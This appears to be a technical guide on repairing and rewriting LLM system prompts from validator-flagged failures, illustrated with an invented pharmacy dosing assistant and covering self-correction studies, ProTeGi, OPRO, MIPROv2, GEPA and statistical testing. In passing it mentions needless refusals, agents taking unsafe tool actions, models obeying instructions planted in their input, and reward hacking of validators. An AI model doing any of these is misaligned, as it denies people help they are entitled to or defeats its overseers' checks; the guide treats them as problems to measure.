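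Checking each answer several times can reduce the misses, but it doesn't always. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from drawing new answers, and points out that repeated agreement from a learned judge does not show that the judge is sound. Iyengar measured the effect with eight LLM judges, picking one at random for each call. On the MATH-500 problems, a majority of nine calls accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for a single call. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more votes mostly confirmed the mistake. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and accepted slightly more right ones. The pharmacy would have to test repeated checking on labelled answers before paying for the extra calls.

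### Three repairs on the same 426 outputs

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) compared blind retry, self-repair and rewriting by another model. They sent 1,200 prompts about healthcare, finance, law, education, customer support and code to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their validator scored the 4,276 usable outputs from 0 to 10 on fairness, safety, reliability, transparency, privacy, accountability, inclusivity and user impact. It flagged 426 outputs with an overall score below 7.0. Each flagged output went through all three repairs, with up to three attempts per repair.

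| Repair | Passed, all eight dimensions | Passed, five dimensions | Utility after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Self-repair with the validator's feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Rewrite by a safety-tuned model, with feedback | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

Utility is GPT-5.2's rating of an output from 1 to 5, averaged over helpfulness, specificity, actionability, completeness and tone. The flagged outputs started at 4.70, and the safety-tuned model cut this by 22.3%. The small difference between the other two repairs was not statistically significant.

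The five-dimension column leaves out transparency, accountability and inclusivity. Between 82% and 93% of all outputs failed on each of these, and rewriting rarely helped, partly because the validator required things like source citations and audit trails. Without these three dimensions, feedback beats blind retry by 6.8 percentage points instead of 11.2.

The blind-retry result is another sign that failures cluster. About 90% of first outputs passed, so three fresh tries on ordinary requests would almost always have produced a pass. The 49.1% corresponds to a pass rate of only about 20% per retry. Some of those passes may also reflect noise in the scores, which Verma and colleagues did not check by having the validator rescore the old outputs.

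Self-repair left 169 outputs below the threshold, 112 of them because of the three hard dimensions. Another 21 got worse, which is 12.4% of the failures and about 5% of all outputs that went through self-repair.

The developers' own validator determined all of these passes. It also selected the outputs to repair and generated the feedback, and the safety-tuned model was instructed to satisfy all eight of the validator's dimensions. No person graded the results. Only 0.9% of the 4,276 outputs, or about 38, failed on the safety dimension. Even if all 38 were among the 426 flagged outputs, more than nine in ten of the repairs addressed something else. The 96.9% figure shows that a model can use feedback to meet this validator's criteria, with some loss of usefulness, but it is weak evidence that the rewritten answers were safer.

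Verma and colleagues' other experiment had better labels. Three annotators agreed on which of 400 tool-use scenarios were unsafe, and the same four models then worked through them as agents, with tools for things like payments and file systems. Without protection, 10.6% of runs ended in an unsafe action. Checking each proposed action and blocking the bad ones lowered this to 7.7%. Letting the agent revise its plan after a block lowered it to 7.1%, but this further drop could easily be chance. None of the 31 revisions led to a different unsafe action, so the repair step did no visible harm, but most of the reduction came from blocking.

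### When models correct themselves

Interest in self-correction grew in 2023, when *Self-Refine* reported that models could improve their answers by criticising them. Later that year, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. Those experiments used models now several generations old, and newer work has studied which tasks and kinds of feedback lead to improvement.

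Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to reconsider their answers with no outside information. The gains were largest on logic puzzles where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. On these, Mistral Large went from 35% to 65% correct, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a hard reasoning benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Only 35% had been right initially, so it lost more than a third of its correct answers. The pharmacy runs a similar risk when it re-prompts after a false flag, because it is then telling the model that a safe answer is wrong.

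Models find it harder to correct their own answers to open-ended questions. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. Over five rounds without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5's from 27.5% to 29.1%. When the researchers told the models which requirements they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. Because the feedback came from the same checklist used for scoring, this shows that models can act on specific complaints, but not that their answers are good in other respects.

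In another *RefineBench* experiment, the models were told about only half of the requirements. They fixed the faults they were told about and mostly left the others. If an LLM judge reports only the short interval in the pharmacy's answer, the model may correct the interval but still omit the overdose warning. Giving the model the full set of rules helps. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it could see the whole checklist but got no advice on how to fix anything.

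Models' main weakness seems to be noticing their own errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models miss mistakes in their own output that they catch when the same mistakes come from outside. This suggests that a developer could try presenting the flagged answer as someone else's draft, although the benchmark did not test that in a repair loop. More capable models may not be better at correcting themselves. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, possibly because a strong model's remaining errors are harder. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) is more favourable. It reports clear gains both with and without outside sources, though the gains were steadier with them.

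Models correct more of their mistakes when the feedback is specific. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4.1 mini the correct answer and had it explain a model's mistakes without revealing that answer. After ten rounds, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of a set of competition mathematics problems, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Every model still scored lower than it would have if it had used all the feedback.

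Models vary widely in how well they follow corrections. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary code to check writing tasks such as hitting an exact word count, and reported every remaining violation to the model after each of up to eight revisions. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, and Qwen3 1.7B in 17.4%. Larger models did not always do better, since Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8% and Qwen3 32B 56.0%. The remaining problem in a repair loop with a top model is therefore mostly the validator, but a developer using a cheaper model has to test whether it can act on correct feedback at all.

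### When to stop

In *Feedback Friction*, most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) found that answers also stabilize over repeated rounds without outside feedback. However, a wrong answer can be just as stable as a right one.

A repeated answer is a useful signal to stop re-prompting. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, between 79% and 90% of failed attempts, depending on the task, included an exact copy of an earlier draft. On the word-count tasks, the odds of later success for a model that had kept repeating itself through the fourth revision were about 5% of the odds for one that had not, after adjusting for how far each still was from the target. Clearing the conversation history often stopped the repetition but seldom led to a successful answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the share of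 attempts that moved on to a new draft by 42 percentage points, but raised final success by only 11.

Repeated revision can also make an output less safe. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) tracked code through ten rounds of model revision and found that vulnerabilities often increased, even when the prompt asked for better security. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports that security got worse in 28.6% of GPT-4o's revision chains when prompts explicitly asked it to harden the code. Both experiments kept asking for improvements, whereas a repair loop stops once an output passes validation. A loop whose outputs keep failing closely resembles these experiments.

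A sensible rule for the pharmacy is to re-prompt once with the validator's reason and the full label, re-prompt a second time only if the new answer differs from the old one, and then refer the question to a pharmacist. If the validator's misses are independent, this limits the chance of releasing an unsafe answer to 27% on questions the assistant always gets wrong, compared with 34% for four attempts. Stopping after one re-prompt would lower it to 19%.

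## Writing prompt variants from collected failures

Each entry in the pharmacy's log holds a customer's question, the flagged answer and the validator's reason for flagging it. A developer could paste the whole log into a language model and ask for a better system prompt, but the new prompt would inherit the validator's errors.

### Cleaning and sorting the log

Suppose the invented pharmacy's log for one month holds 80 flags. At the validator's error rates, about 39 of the flagged answers are unsafe and 41 are safe. The validator tends to flag answers that state doses, intervals and overdose warnings, so many of the 41 safe answers will contain them. If a model treats these answers as failures when it writes new prompts, those prompts could tell the assistant to stop giving doses and warnings. A pharmacist can sort all 80 answers into safe and unsafe in 80 minutes. The safe ones can then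 serve as examples of what a new prompt must still produce.

Some failures never reach the log. About four unsafe answers passed the validator that month, and the pharmacy will learn of them only through complaints or spot checks. The log also omits needless refusals, because "please ask a pharmacist" breaks no rule. To find them, someone has to search the passed answers for that phrase and read the questions that led to it.

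The collected failures should include refusals as well as unsafe answers, because the two call for opposite corrections. In *AutoSpec* (2026), which describes a system for revising the safety rules of AI agents, a missed unsafe action means a rule is too narrow and needs broadening, while a false alarm means it is too broad and needs tightening. If the writer sees only unsafe answers, every revision will add restrictions. Khan and colleagues therefore give their rewriting model up to eight failures at a time, drawn from unsafe answers, cases where the model obeyed instructions planted in its input, and refusals of harmless requests.

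The pharmacist next groups the 39 unsafe answers by cause. In 17, the customer gave the time of the last dose and the assistant ignored it. In nine, the customer never gave the time and the assistant guessed. In eight, the assistant overlooked paracetamol in another product, such as a cold remedy. The other five have nothing in common. The validator may label most of these answers "interval too short", but they need different fixes. The first group needs an instruction to check the interval, the second an instruction to ask for the missing time, and the third a list of products that contain paracetamol. The five unrelated failures may not justify any change to the prompt.

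Before anyone writes the variants, the pharmacy should also set aside some cases for choosing among them. It can add variety to the rest. In Khan and colleagues' system, a model takes up to six harmful requests that the system already handles, writes harder versions of them, and adds those to the pool. The pharmacy could do the same by changing the drug, the interval or the phrasing.

### ProTeGi, OPRO and MIPROv2

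A person can write prompt variants from collected failures by hand. Researchers began automating this with language models a few years ago, and the early methods differ mainly in which validator output they use.

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, which turns errors into written criticism. In the paper's experiments, one round went as follows.

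1. Run the current prompt on 64 labelled cases and collect the wrong answers.
2. Show a language model the prompt and four of the errors, and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have caused them.
3. For each reason, have the model edit the prompt to fix the problem.
4. Have the model paraphrase each edited prompt twice.
5. Test a random eight of the new prompts from each parent, and carry the best four overall into the next round.

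On four classification tasks, ProTeGi improved on engineers' quickly written prompts by an average of 15.3%. Test scores peaked after about three rounds.

One task was to detect jailbreaks, which are messages meant to make a model break its own rules. With the starting prompt, the model missed a message that asked for child grooming techniques "for my school project". The written criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks, and the edited prompt told the model to classify whether a message was about grooming. The edited prompt would catch this message, but it no longer tests for jailbreaks.

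*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces OPRO, which searches for better prompts using scores, without criticism. A language model receives the 20 best prompts so far with their scores, plus three example problems, and writes a prompt meant to score higher. It does this eight times per round, and OPRO adds the new prompts and their scores to the list. On school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 60.8% with "Let's solve the problem" and 80.2% with OPRO's best prompt, which began "Take a deep breath".

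The model learns which wordings scored well, but not why. Yang and colleagues tried replacing the random examples it sees with failed cases, and the results were similar. They concluded that the errors alone were not enough to identify their cause. Learning from scores in this way would be risky for the pharmacy if the scores counted only flags, because the most cautious prompts would probably rank highest and the model would write more like them.

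Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) also use successes. Their method, MIPRO, from *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, runs the current prompt on training cases and keeps high-scoring outputs as worked examples. A language model then writes a set of candidate instructions. A statistical model predicts which combination of instructions and examples will score well, and MIPRO tests that combination on a small batch of cases and updates the prediction. It periodically runs the leading combination on all the training cases and returns the best one at the end. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that examples often gave the largest gains, but that instructions mattered more for tasks with conditional rules, which dosing also has.

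Using passed outputs as examples can put violations that the validator missed into the prompt itself. In the tests reported in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the later version, MIPROv2, built 18 sets of up to four examples each. About 0.55% of the answers that the pharmacy's validator passes are unsafe, so 72 passed answers chosen at random, enough to fill those sets, would include at least one unsafe answer about a third of the time. If the set containing that answer won, the system prompt would include a dangerous answer for the assistant to imitate.

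### GEPA step by step

Agrawal and colleagues' own method, GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), combines written criticism with a different way of choosing which prompt to revise. It starts with one prompt, a feedback set of cases for writing revisions, and a validation set for choosing among prompts. It scores the starting prompt on every validation case, then repeats the following steps.

1. Choose a parent from the pool of prompts.
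2. Run the parent on a minibatch of three cases from the feedback set, and collect the outputs, scores and written feedback.
3. Give these to a language model along with the parent prompt. The model reflects on what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same three cases, and discard it if the average score has not improved.
5. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on every validation case.

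When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

Step 2 differs from ProTeGi in using written feedback. For the customer with the headache, ProTeGi would give its model only the fact that the answer was wrong, and the model would have to infer why. GEPA would also give its model the explanation that one hour had passed and the label requires six. A pharmacist's notes could also be used as this feedback.

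The retest in step 4 saves money. At the pharmacy, rejecting a bad revision takes six answers, three from each prompt, instead of the 100 needed for full validation. But a narrow patch can easily pass this retest, because the model wrote it to fix those three cases. It then stays in the pool even if it does badly in validation. The pharmacy should also avoid filling its feedback set with random traffic, because if 5% of answers are unsafe, 86% of random minibatches of three would contain no unsafe answer.

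GEPA chooses the parent in step 1 by looking at individual cases. It first drops any prompt that another prompt matches on every validation case and beats on at least one. Let $f_k$ be the number of validation cases on which prompt $k$ has the best score, counting ties. The chance of choosing prompt $k$ is

$$\Pr(k) = \frac{f_k}{\sum_j f_j}.$$

Suppose the pharmacy has three prompts and four validation cases. Prompt A handles cases 1, 2 and 3. Prompt B handles case 3 and case 4, a harmless question that A refuses. Prompt C handles only cases 1 and 2, so GEPA drops it because A handles both of those and case 3. A has the best score on three cases and B on two, so GEPA revises A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. A method that always revised the prompt with the highest overall score would never build on B, the only prompt that answers the harmless question.

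This choice made a large difference in Agrawal and colleagues' tests. On four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, the starting prompts scored 48.8 on average. Always revising the best prompt raised this to 54.9, while GEPA's sampling raised it to 61.3. On six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2 reached 58.7. For systems that use several prompts, GEPA has an optional merge step, which helped GPT-4.1 Mini slightly and hurt Qwen3 8B. The pharmacy has only one system prompt, so this step doesn't apply.

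The task closest to safety was rewriting a user's request so that an outside model could help without seeing private details. The score combined response quality with the amount of private information leaked, and the feedback listed both. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 78.6 to 94.5.

One run on this task started with a two-sentence prompt that scored 82.3. The first three revisions on the path to the winner raised the score to 91.0, 94.4 and then 94.7, by which point the prompt was more than a page long. The longest version illustrated what to remove with a person's name, a place name and the name of a system from past requests, so the prompt itself contained private details. GEPA's standard reflection instructions encourage this, since they tell the model to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information" and include it. The pharmacy should strip personal details from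 its log before giving it to any model.

The top-scoring prompt can still owe its score to luck or to exploiting the scoring. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies the first problem in GEPA and MIPROv2, and *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) explores the second with GEPA. Validator errors also affect how the prompt variants are written, and the effect depends on the method.

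| Method | What it takes from the validator | Effect of a false flag | Effect of a missed violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProTeGi | Which cases failed | The model looks for a fault behind a safe answer | The case never reaches the model |
| OPRO | Each prompt's average score | A good prompt moves down the list | A bad prompt moves up the list |
| MIPROv2 | Which outputs passed, and average scores | A good example is lost | An unsafe answer can become an example |
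| GEPA | Scores and written reasons for each case | A mistaken reason can become an instruction | The prompt looks good on that case and is more likely to become a parent |

### One failure, three variants

A single failure can lead to very different prompts, whether a person or a program writes them. In the case of the customer with the headache, the hypothetical pharmacy considers these additions to its prompt.

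- **Narrow patch:** "If a customer took two Extra Strength Tylenol caplets an hour ago, tell them to wait another five hours."
- **General rule:** "Before approving any dose, check its size, the time since the last dose and the 24-hour total against the label. Ask for any detail you need and do not have."
- **Broad refusal:** "Do not say whether a customer can take another dose. Refer them to a pharmacist."

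All the prompt variants prevent the original mistake, so retesting that case cannot distinguish between them. The pharmacy can predict where the variants will differ and write test questions for those cases.

| Customer's question | Right answer | Likely result of the narrow patch | Likely result of the general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took two caplets seven hours ago and nothing else today; can I take two more? | Yes | Correct | Correct |
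| Took 400 mg of ibuprofen an hour ago; can I take 400 mg more? | Wait | Still unsafe | Correct |
| Took a cold remedy with paracetamol an hour ago; can I take Tylenol? | Wait | Still unsafe | Unsafe if the assistant overlooks the shared ingredient |
| Took Tylenol "this morning"; can I take more? | Ask when | A guess | Correct |
| Can I take Tylenol with food? | Yes | Correct | May ask needless questions |

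The general rule needs another sentence about adding up the same ingredient across products. It could also make the assistant ask for details it already has or doesn't need, as the dosing checklist did with GPT-5.4-mini.

The broad refusal would turn away the first four customers in the table and perhaps the fifth. Suppose 30 of the pharmacy's 100 test questions ask whether a dose is allowed and have a definite answer. The current prompt gives about five unsafe answers across all 100, so refusing these 30 would prevent at most about five unsafe answers and lose at least about 25 safe ones.

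### Why patched prompts grow and narrow

If the pharmacy adopts the narrow patch, the ibuprofen question will fail next month and lead to another patch. Adding a clause is the easiest way to fix a few failures, and a score based on those failures gives no reason to delete or combine older clauses. The prompt therefore gets longer, and more of it concerns situations that rarely come up again.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, call the result prompt distributional overfitting, and describe the waste in a prompt $p$ as

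$$I(p) = |p| \times \bigl(1 - \bar{s}(p)\bigr),$$

where $|p|$ is its length in tokens and $\bar{s}(p)$ is the average share of inputs to which its instructions are relevant. Suppose the pharmacy's prompt has 400 tokens and ten instructions, each relevant to 60% of questions. Its waste is 160. Ten patches of 30 tokens, each relevant to 1% of questions, would make the prompt 75% longer and triple its waste to about 487. In practice nobody can measure $\bar{s}$ exactly, so Fu and colleagues use the formula as a guide and have a language model judge whether an edit makes the instructions narrower.

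Before each rewrite, their method, TextReg, uses a language model to classify each criticism as a general rule, a patch for one case or a matter of style, and keeps only the general rules. It also counts the rules that recur, which makes it more likely to accept them again. After the rewrite, it compares the old and new prompts. If the prompt has grown by more than 20%, the next rewrite includes a request to shorten it. If the instructions have become narrower, the next rewrite includes a request to generalise them. When such a request conflicts with a correction that the task needs, the correction takes priority.

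Fu and colleagues compared TextReg with TextGrad, an earlier method that rewrites prompts from written criticism without these controls. Each method ran for 12 steps with three training cases per step. For two of the tasks, the training cases were puzzles with three objects, and the tests used versions with five or seven. Over those steps, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351, and its accuracy on the seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts ended at 160 tokens, with 47.0% accuracy. Length doesn't fully explain the difference, because another method, REVOLVE, ended with shorter prompts than TextReg (131 tokens) but lower accuracy (43.9%). On seven-object tracking puzzles, adding a plain length penalty to TextGrad raised accuracy only from 57.7% to 58.6%, while TextReg reached 64.1%.

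On new puzzles of the original size, TextGrad scored higher than TextReg, with 89.8% against 86.0% on three-object tracking. A developer who compared the two prompts on cases like the training cases would have picked TextGrad's longer prompt, which did worse on the harder puzzles.

Some of TextReg's advantage has other causes. It called the rewriting model 174 times per run, compared with 84 for TextGrad. Given a similar number of calls and eight rewrites to choose from at each step, TextGrad reached 63.6% on seven-object tracking, almost level with TextReg, but it stayed behind on the other three puzzle tests. The main tests also changed both the model and the puzzles. With Llama-3-8B, TextReg led by 10.3 points on seven-object tracking, but by only 3.2 when the same model had also run the training cases. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the lead was 1.5 points. The results support the explanation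 of how prompts become too narrow, but they come from reasoning tasks with small or mid-sized models, so they don't show how much this affects safety in a current product.

Detailed prompts can also work well on a model they weren't written for. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B and ran them on GPT-4.1 Mini, where they beat the starting prompts by 9.0 points. The tasks stayed the same, so this result doesn't rule out the problem Fu and colleagues found with harder puzzles.

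Software can also store narrow cases outside the system prompt and add only the most similar ones to each new question. Krazius and colleagues tried this with the same pools of labelled examples that they used for rewriting prompts. Rewriting stayed at about 74% accuracy with every pool size, while retrieving the five most similar examples for each question gave 75.8% with a pool of 100 and 78.3% with 300. They tested only the top configurations on each task for statistical significance and found no significant differences, so retrieval is worth trying but not proven to work better.

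### Limits on edits

A developer can also restrict what the writer may change. In Khan and colleagues' system, each proposal can make only one change, such as adding a clause to the safety prompt, editing a detection rule or adjusting a threshold. Before scoring the change, the software checks that new text is no longer than 500 characters and that the whole safety prompt stays under 6,000. It also rejects certain phrases that would weaken safety unconditionally, including "always comply" and "regardless of harm". If a proposal fails a check, the software restores the previous version exactly.

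Making one change at a time helps a developer trace a difference in scores to a particular edit, but it can miss edits that work only together. At the pharmacy, an instruction to add up paracetamol across products may have no effect until the prompt also lists which products contain it, so the pharmacy should test the two edits as a single change.

A length cap limits how much patches can add to the prompt, but it doesn't remove old ones. Khan and colleagues permit adding a clause to the safety prompt but not deleting or rewriting one, so the prompt can only grow until it reaches the cap. The pharmacy would do better to allow deletions and merges, and to test whether each old clause still prevents any failures.

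A check for banned phrases catches only obvious wording. "Give a clear yes or no to every dosing question" contains none of the phrases above, but it would stop the assistant from asking when a customer took their last dose. "Refuse every question about medicines" would also pass. A pharmacist should therefore read every proposed change before the pharmacy scores it. This takes less than a minute when the change is 500 characters or shorter.

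## Ranking the variants and allowing for chance

The invented pharmacy now has 20 prompt variants that a pharmacist has read and cleared for scoring. It could run each one on 100 customer questions, count the unsafe answers and keep the variant with the fewest. Even with a perfect validator, that count would partly reflect luck, and choosing the lowest tends to select the luckiest variant. The calculations below assume a perfect validator. A real one also makes systematic errors, which testing more questions does not remove.

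### Twenty equal prompts and one apparent winner

Suppose that all 20 variants are equally safe. Each gives an unsafe answer to 5% of questions, and the pharmacy tests each on its own random sample of 100. A variant averages five unsafe answers, but the chance that it gives two or fewer is

$$\Pr(X \le 2) = 0.95^{100} + 100(0.05)(0.95)^{99} + \binom{100}{2}(0.05)^2(0.95)^{98} = 0.118.$$

The three terms are the chances of no, one and two unsafe answers. Each variant therefore has an 88.2% chance of giving three or more unsafe answers, and the chance that all 20 variants do is $0.882^{20}$, or about 8%. In the other 92% of cases, at least one variant has a measured unsafe rate of 2% or less.

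On average, the best of the 20 variants shows a rate of 1.4%. The pharmacy would believe it had removed more than two thirds of its unsafe answers, but the rate after the switch would still be 5%. Testing fewer variants reduces the problem. With five, the chance of seeing a rate of 2% or less is 47%. Testing on more questions also helps, and with 1,000 per variant, the best of 20 shows about 3.7%.

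Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It happens whenever someone compares several options on the same labelled data and reports the best score. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that it doesn't depend on training a model.

The pharmacy would actually run all 20 variants on the same 100 questions. If the list contains few hard questions, every variant looks safer and the ranking stays the same. In the extreme case, all the variants fail on the same questions, so the chance that at least one shows 2% or less is 12%, as for a single variant. Real variants fall between this case and full independence. Suppose that 3% of questions get an unsafe answer from every variant, and that each variant fails independently on another 2%. The chance that at least one shows 2% or less is then 41%, and the best variant's measured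 rate averages 3.1%. Sharing the questions therefore cuts the average overstatement of safety from 3.6 percentage points to 1.9.

Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives a formula for separating the two. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the variants' true rates, and $e$ the standard deviation of the luck that they do not share. Then

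$$\text{apparent lead} = \kappa_K\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}, \qquad \text{real share of it} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}.$$

The lead is measured against the average variant, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.87 for 20 variants. In the shared-question example, $e$ is about 1.4 percentage points. If the true rates have a standard deviation of one point around 5%, the winner appears to lead by 3.2 points, and about a third of that lead is real. The pharmacy would see a rate of about 1.8% for a prompt whose true rate is about 3.9%. The formula assumes normal distributions, so it is only a rough guide when the counts are this small.

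In the paper's experiments, Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks. The rewrite that scored highest on 16 cases kept between 1% and 51% of its measured lead over the other rewrites when tested on new cases, depending on the task and model.

### Separate cases for writing, choosing and testing

The pharmacy can get an unbiased estimate of the winning prompt's performance by running it on questions that were not used to choose it. It therefore needs separate sets of cases for writing, choosing and testing, and should use the test set only after it has chosen a prompt. *A Methodological Guide* explains that the test set guards against bias from choosing the prompt, since the model's weights never change and it cannot learn the labelled answers in the usual way.

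The answers can still get into the prompt. Mitra and Mahmud (2026) tested this in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, using the task of deciding whether a courtroom statement counts as hearsay. Accuracy on the 64 test cases rose from 68.8% to 73.4% when the program that rewrote the prompt had no access to those cases, and reached 95.3% when it did.

The pharmacy should keep similar questions in the same set rather than split individual messages at random, because many customers ask almost the same thing. If one question about taking Tylenol an hour after the last dose is in the writing set and another is in the final test, the test partly repeats the case that the prompt was written to fix. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, grouped questions this way for an agent that searches a collection of news articles and writes reports with citations.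 They put all questions about the same article into one set, so no topic appeared in more than one.

A small final test removes the bias but leaves a lot of noise. In *The Winner's Curse*, scoring the starting and final prompts on 64 unused cases reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. On 64 questions, the pharmacy's current prompt would give about three unsafe answers, which is too few to detect much of an improvement. The final set can also be used for only one choice. If the winner does badly and the pharmacy tries the runner-up on the same questions, it is using them to select a prompt again.

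### Comparing two prompts case by case

The pharmacy should rerun the current prompt on the same questions as the variants instead of reusing the logged answers. Some of the 39 unsafe answers in that log happened by chance. Suppose, as in the earlier example of concentrated risk, that 4% of questions always get an unsafe answer and the rest get one about 1% of the time. If the pharmacy reran the unchanged prompt on those 39 questions, about eight would get a safe answer. Comparing any new variant with the log would credit the variant with those eight safe answers.

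The pharmacy can compare the two sets of answers and count the questions that the variant fixes and the ones it breaks. Here are the results for one variant on 400 questions.

| | Variant safe | Variant unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Current prompt safe | 377 | 3 |
| Current prompt unsafe | 12 | 8 |

The variant lowers the number of unsafe answers from 20 to 11. It fixes 12 questions and breaks three. McNemar's test uses only these 15, because the other 385 give no information about which prompt is safer. If the two prompts were equally safe, each of the 15 would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

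$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{15}{0} + \binom{15}{1} + \binom{15}{2} + \binom{15}{3}}{2^{15}} = 2 \times \frac{576}{32{,}768} = 0.035.$$

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) describes a smaller case, with eight fixes and one break among 20 items, for which the same formula gives a p-value of 0.039. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification dataset, uses the exact version of this test because some of its counts are small. It warns that a test for two independent samples would be invalid and less powerful when the prompts are run on the same documents.

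The original list of 100 questions is too short to distinguish a real improvement from chance. If the current prompt gives five unsafe answers on it, even the best possible variant, which fixes all five and introduces no new ones, gets $p = 2/2^5 = 0.0625$, above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The pharmacy needs to make the same comparison for utility, because if it tested only safety, it would adopt the variant without checking whether it is less useful. Suppose that on the same 400 questions, the variant turns 14 correct, usable answers into needless referrals and gains two usable answers elsewhere. The test gives $p = 0.004$, so the evidence that the variant is less useful is stronger than the evidence that it is safer.

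The more variants are tested, the more likely it is that one will look better by chance. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. If the variant above was the best of 20, its p-value of 0.035 becomes 0.70. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested seven alternative prompt configurations for a panel of three GPT-5.5 judges that decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. The best configuration fixed errors on seven of 120 claims and introduced no new ones, for a p-value of 0.016, or 0.11 after correction for seven comparisons. A replication on another 120 claims showed a gain of 5.0 points with a p-value of 0.031, which is more convincing because Ji had already singled out that configuration.

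How many questions would be enough? Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 0.05 level:

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{(p_A - p_B)^2},$$

$$\sigma_D^2 = p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B) - 2\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}.$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two prompts' unsafe rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. To distinguish an unsafe rate of 5% from one of 4%, the pharmacy would need about 6,700 questions per prompt if the failures were unrelated, and about 3,400 if $\rho$ were 0.5. Correcting for 20 comparisons raises the 3,400 to about 6,500. Kotawala calculated that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard.

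Few developers will label thousands of answers to confirm a one-point improvement, so most should expect to identify only large improvements. With $\rho$ at 0.5, about 320 questions would be enough to detect a drop from 5% to 2%.

### Repeated answers

A model can answer the same question differently each time, which adds noise unrelated to the prompt. The score of Ji's unchanged starting prompt varied by about 3.3 points between runs on the same 120 claims, more than half of the best configuration's gain. When Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on 30 competition mathematics problems, the model solved four the first time and three the second.

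Larsen measured this for refusals of harmful requests. At temperature 1.0, the most random setting tested, a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the verdict from repeated sampling 90.3% of the time, and three responses raised this to about 95%. At temperature zero, one response matched 98.7% of the time. Larsen recommends one response per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. The right number may differ for other models, so the pharmacy should run a pilot on its own assistant.

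Repeating questions is a poor substitute for adding new ones. With concentrated risk, one answer to each of 100 questions gives the pharmacy's unsafe rate a standard error of 2.2 points. Four answers to each of those questions lower it only to 2.0, while the same number of answers spread over 400 different questions lowers it to 1.1.

Asking each question several times helps more when both prompts are tested on the same questions, because differences in question difficulty largely cancel out and randomness in the answers makes up more of the remaining noise. Four answers to one question are not independent, so the pharmacy should average them into one score per question before comparing the prompts. Entering them separately in McNemar's test would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

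### More trials for the leading variants

Testing all 20 variants equally uses most of the trials on prompts that the pharmacy will discard. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) describes an alternative called sequential halving, which gives every candidate the same number of trials, drops the worse half, and repeats with the rest. The basic version requires the total number of trials to be fixed in advance.

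For the pharmacy's 2,000 answers, the schedule could look like this.

| Round | Variants left | New questions for each | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 500 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| 3 | 5 | 100 | 500 |
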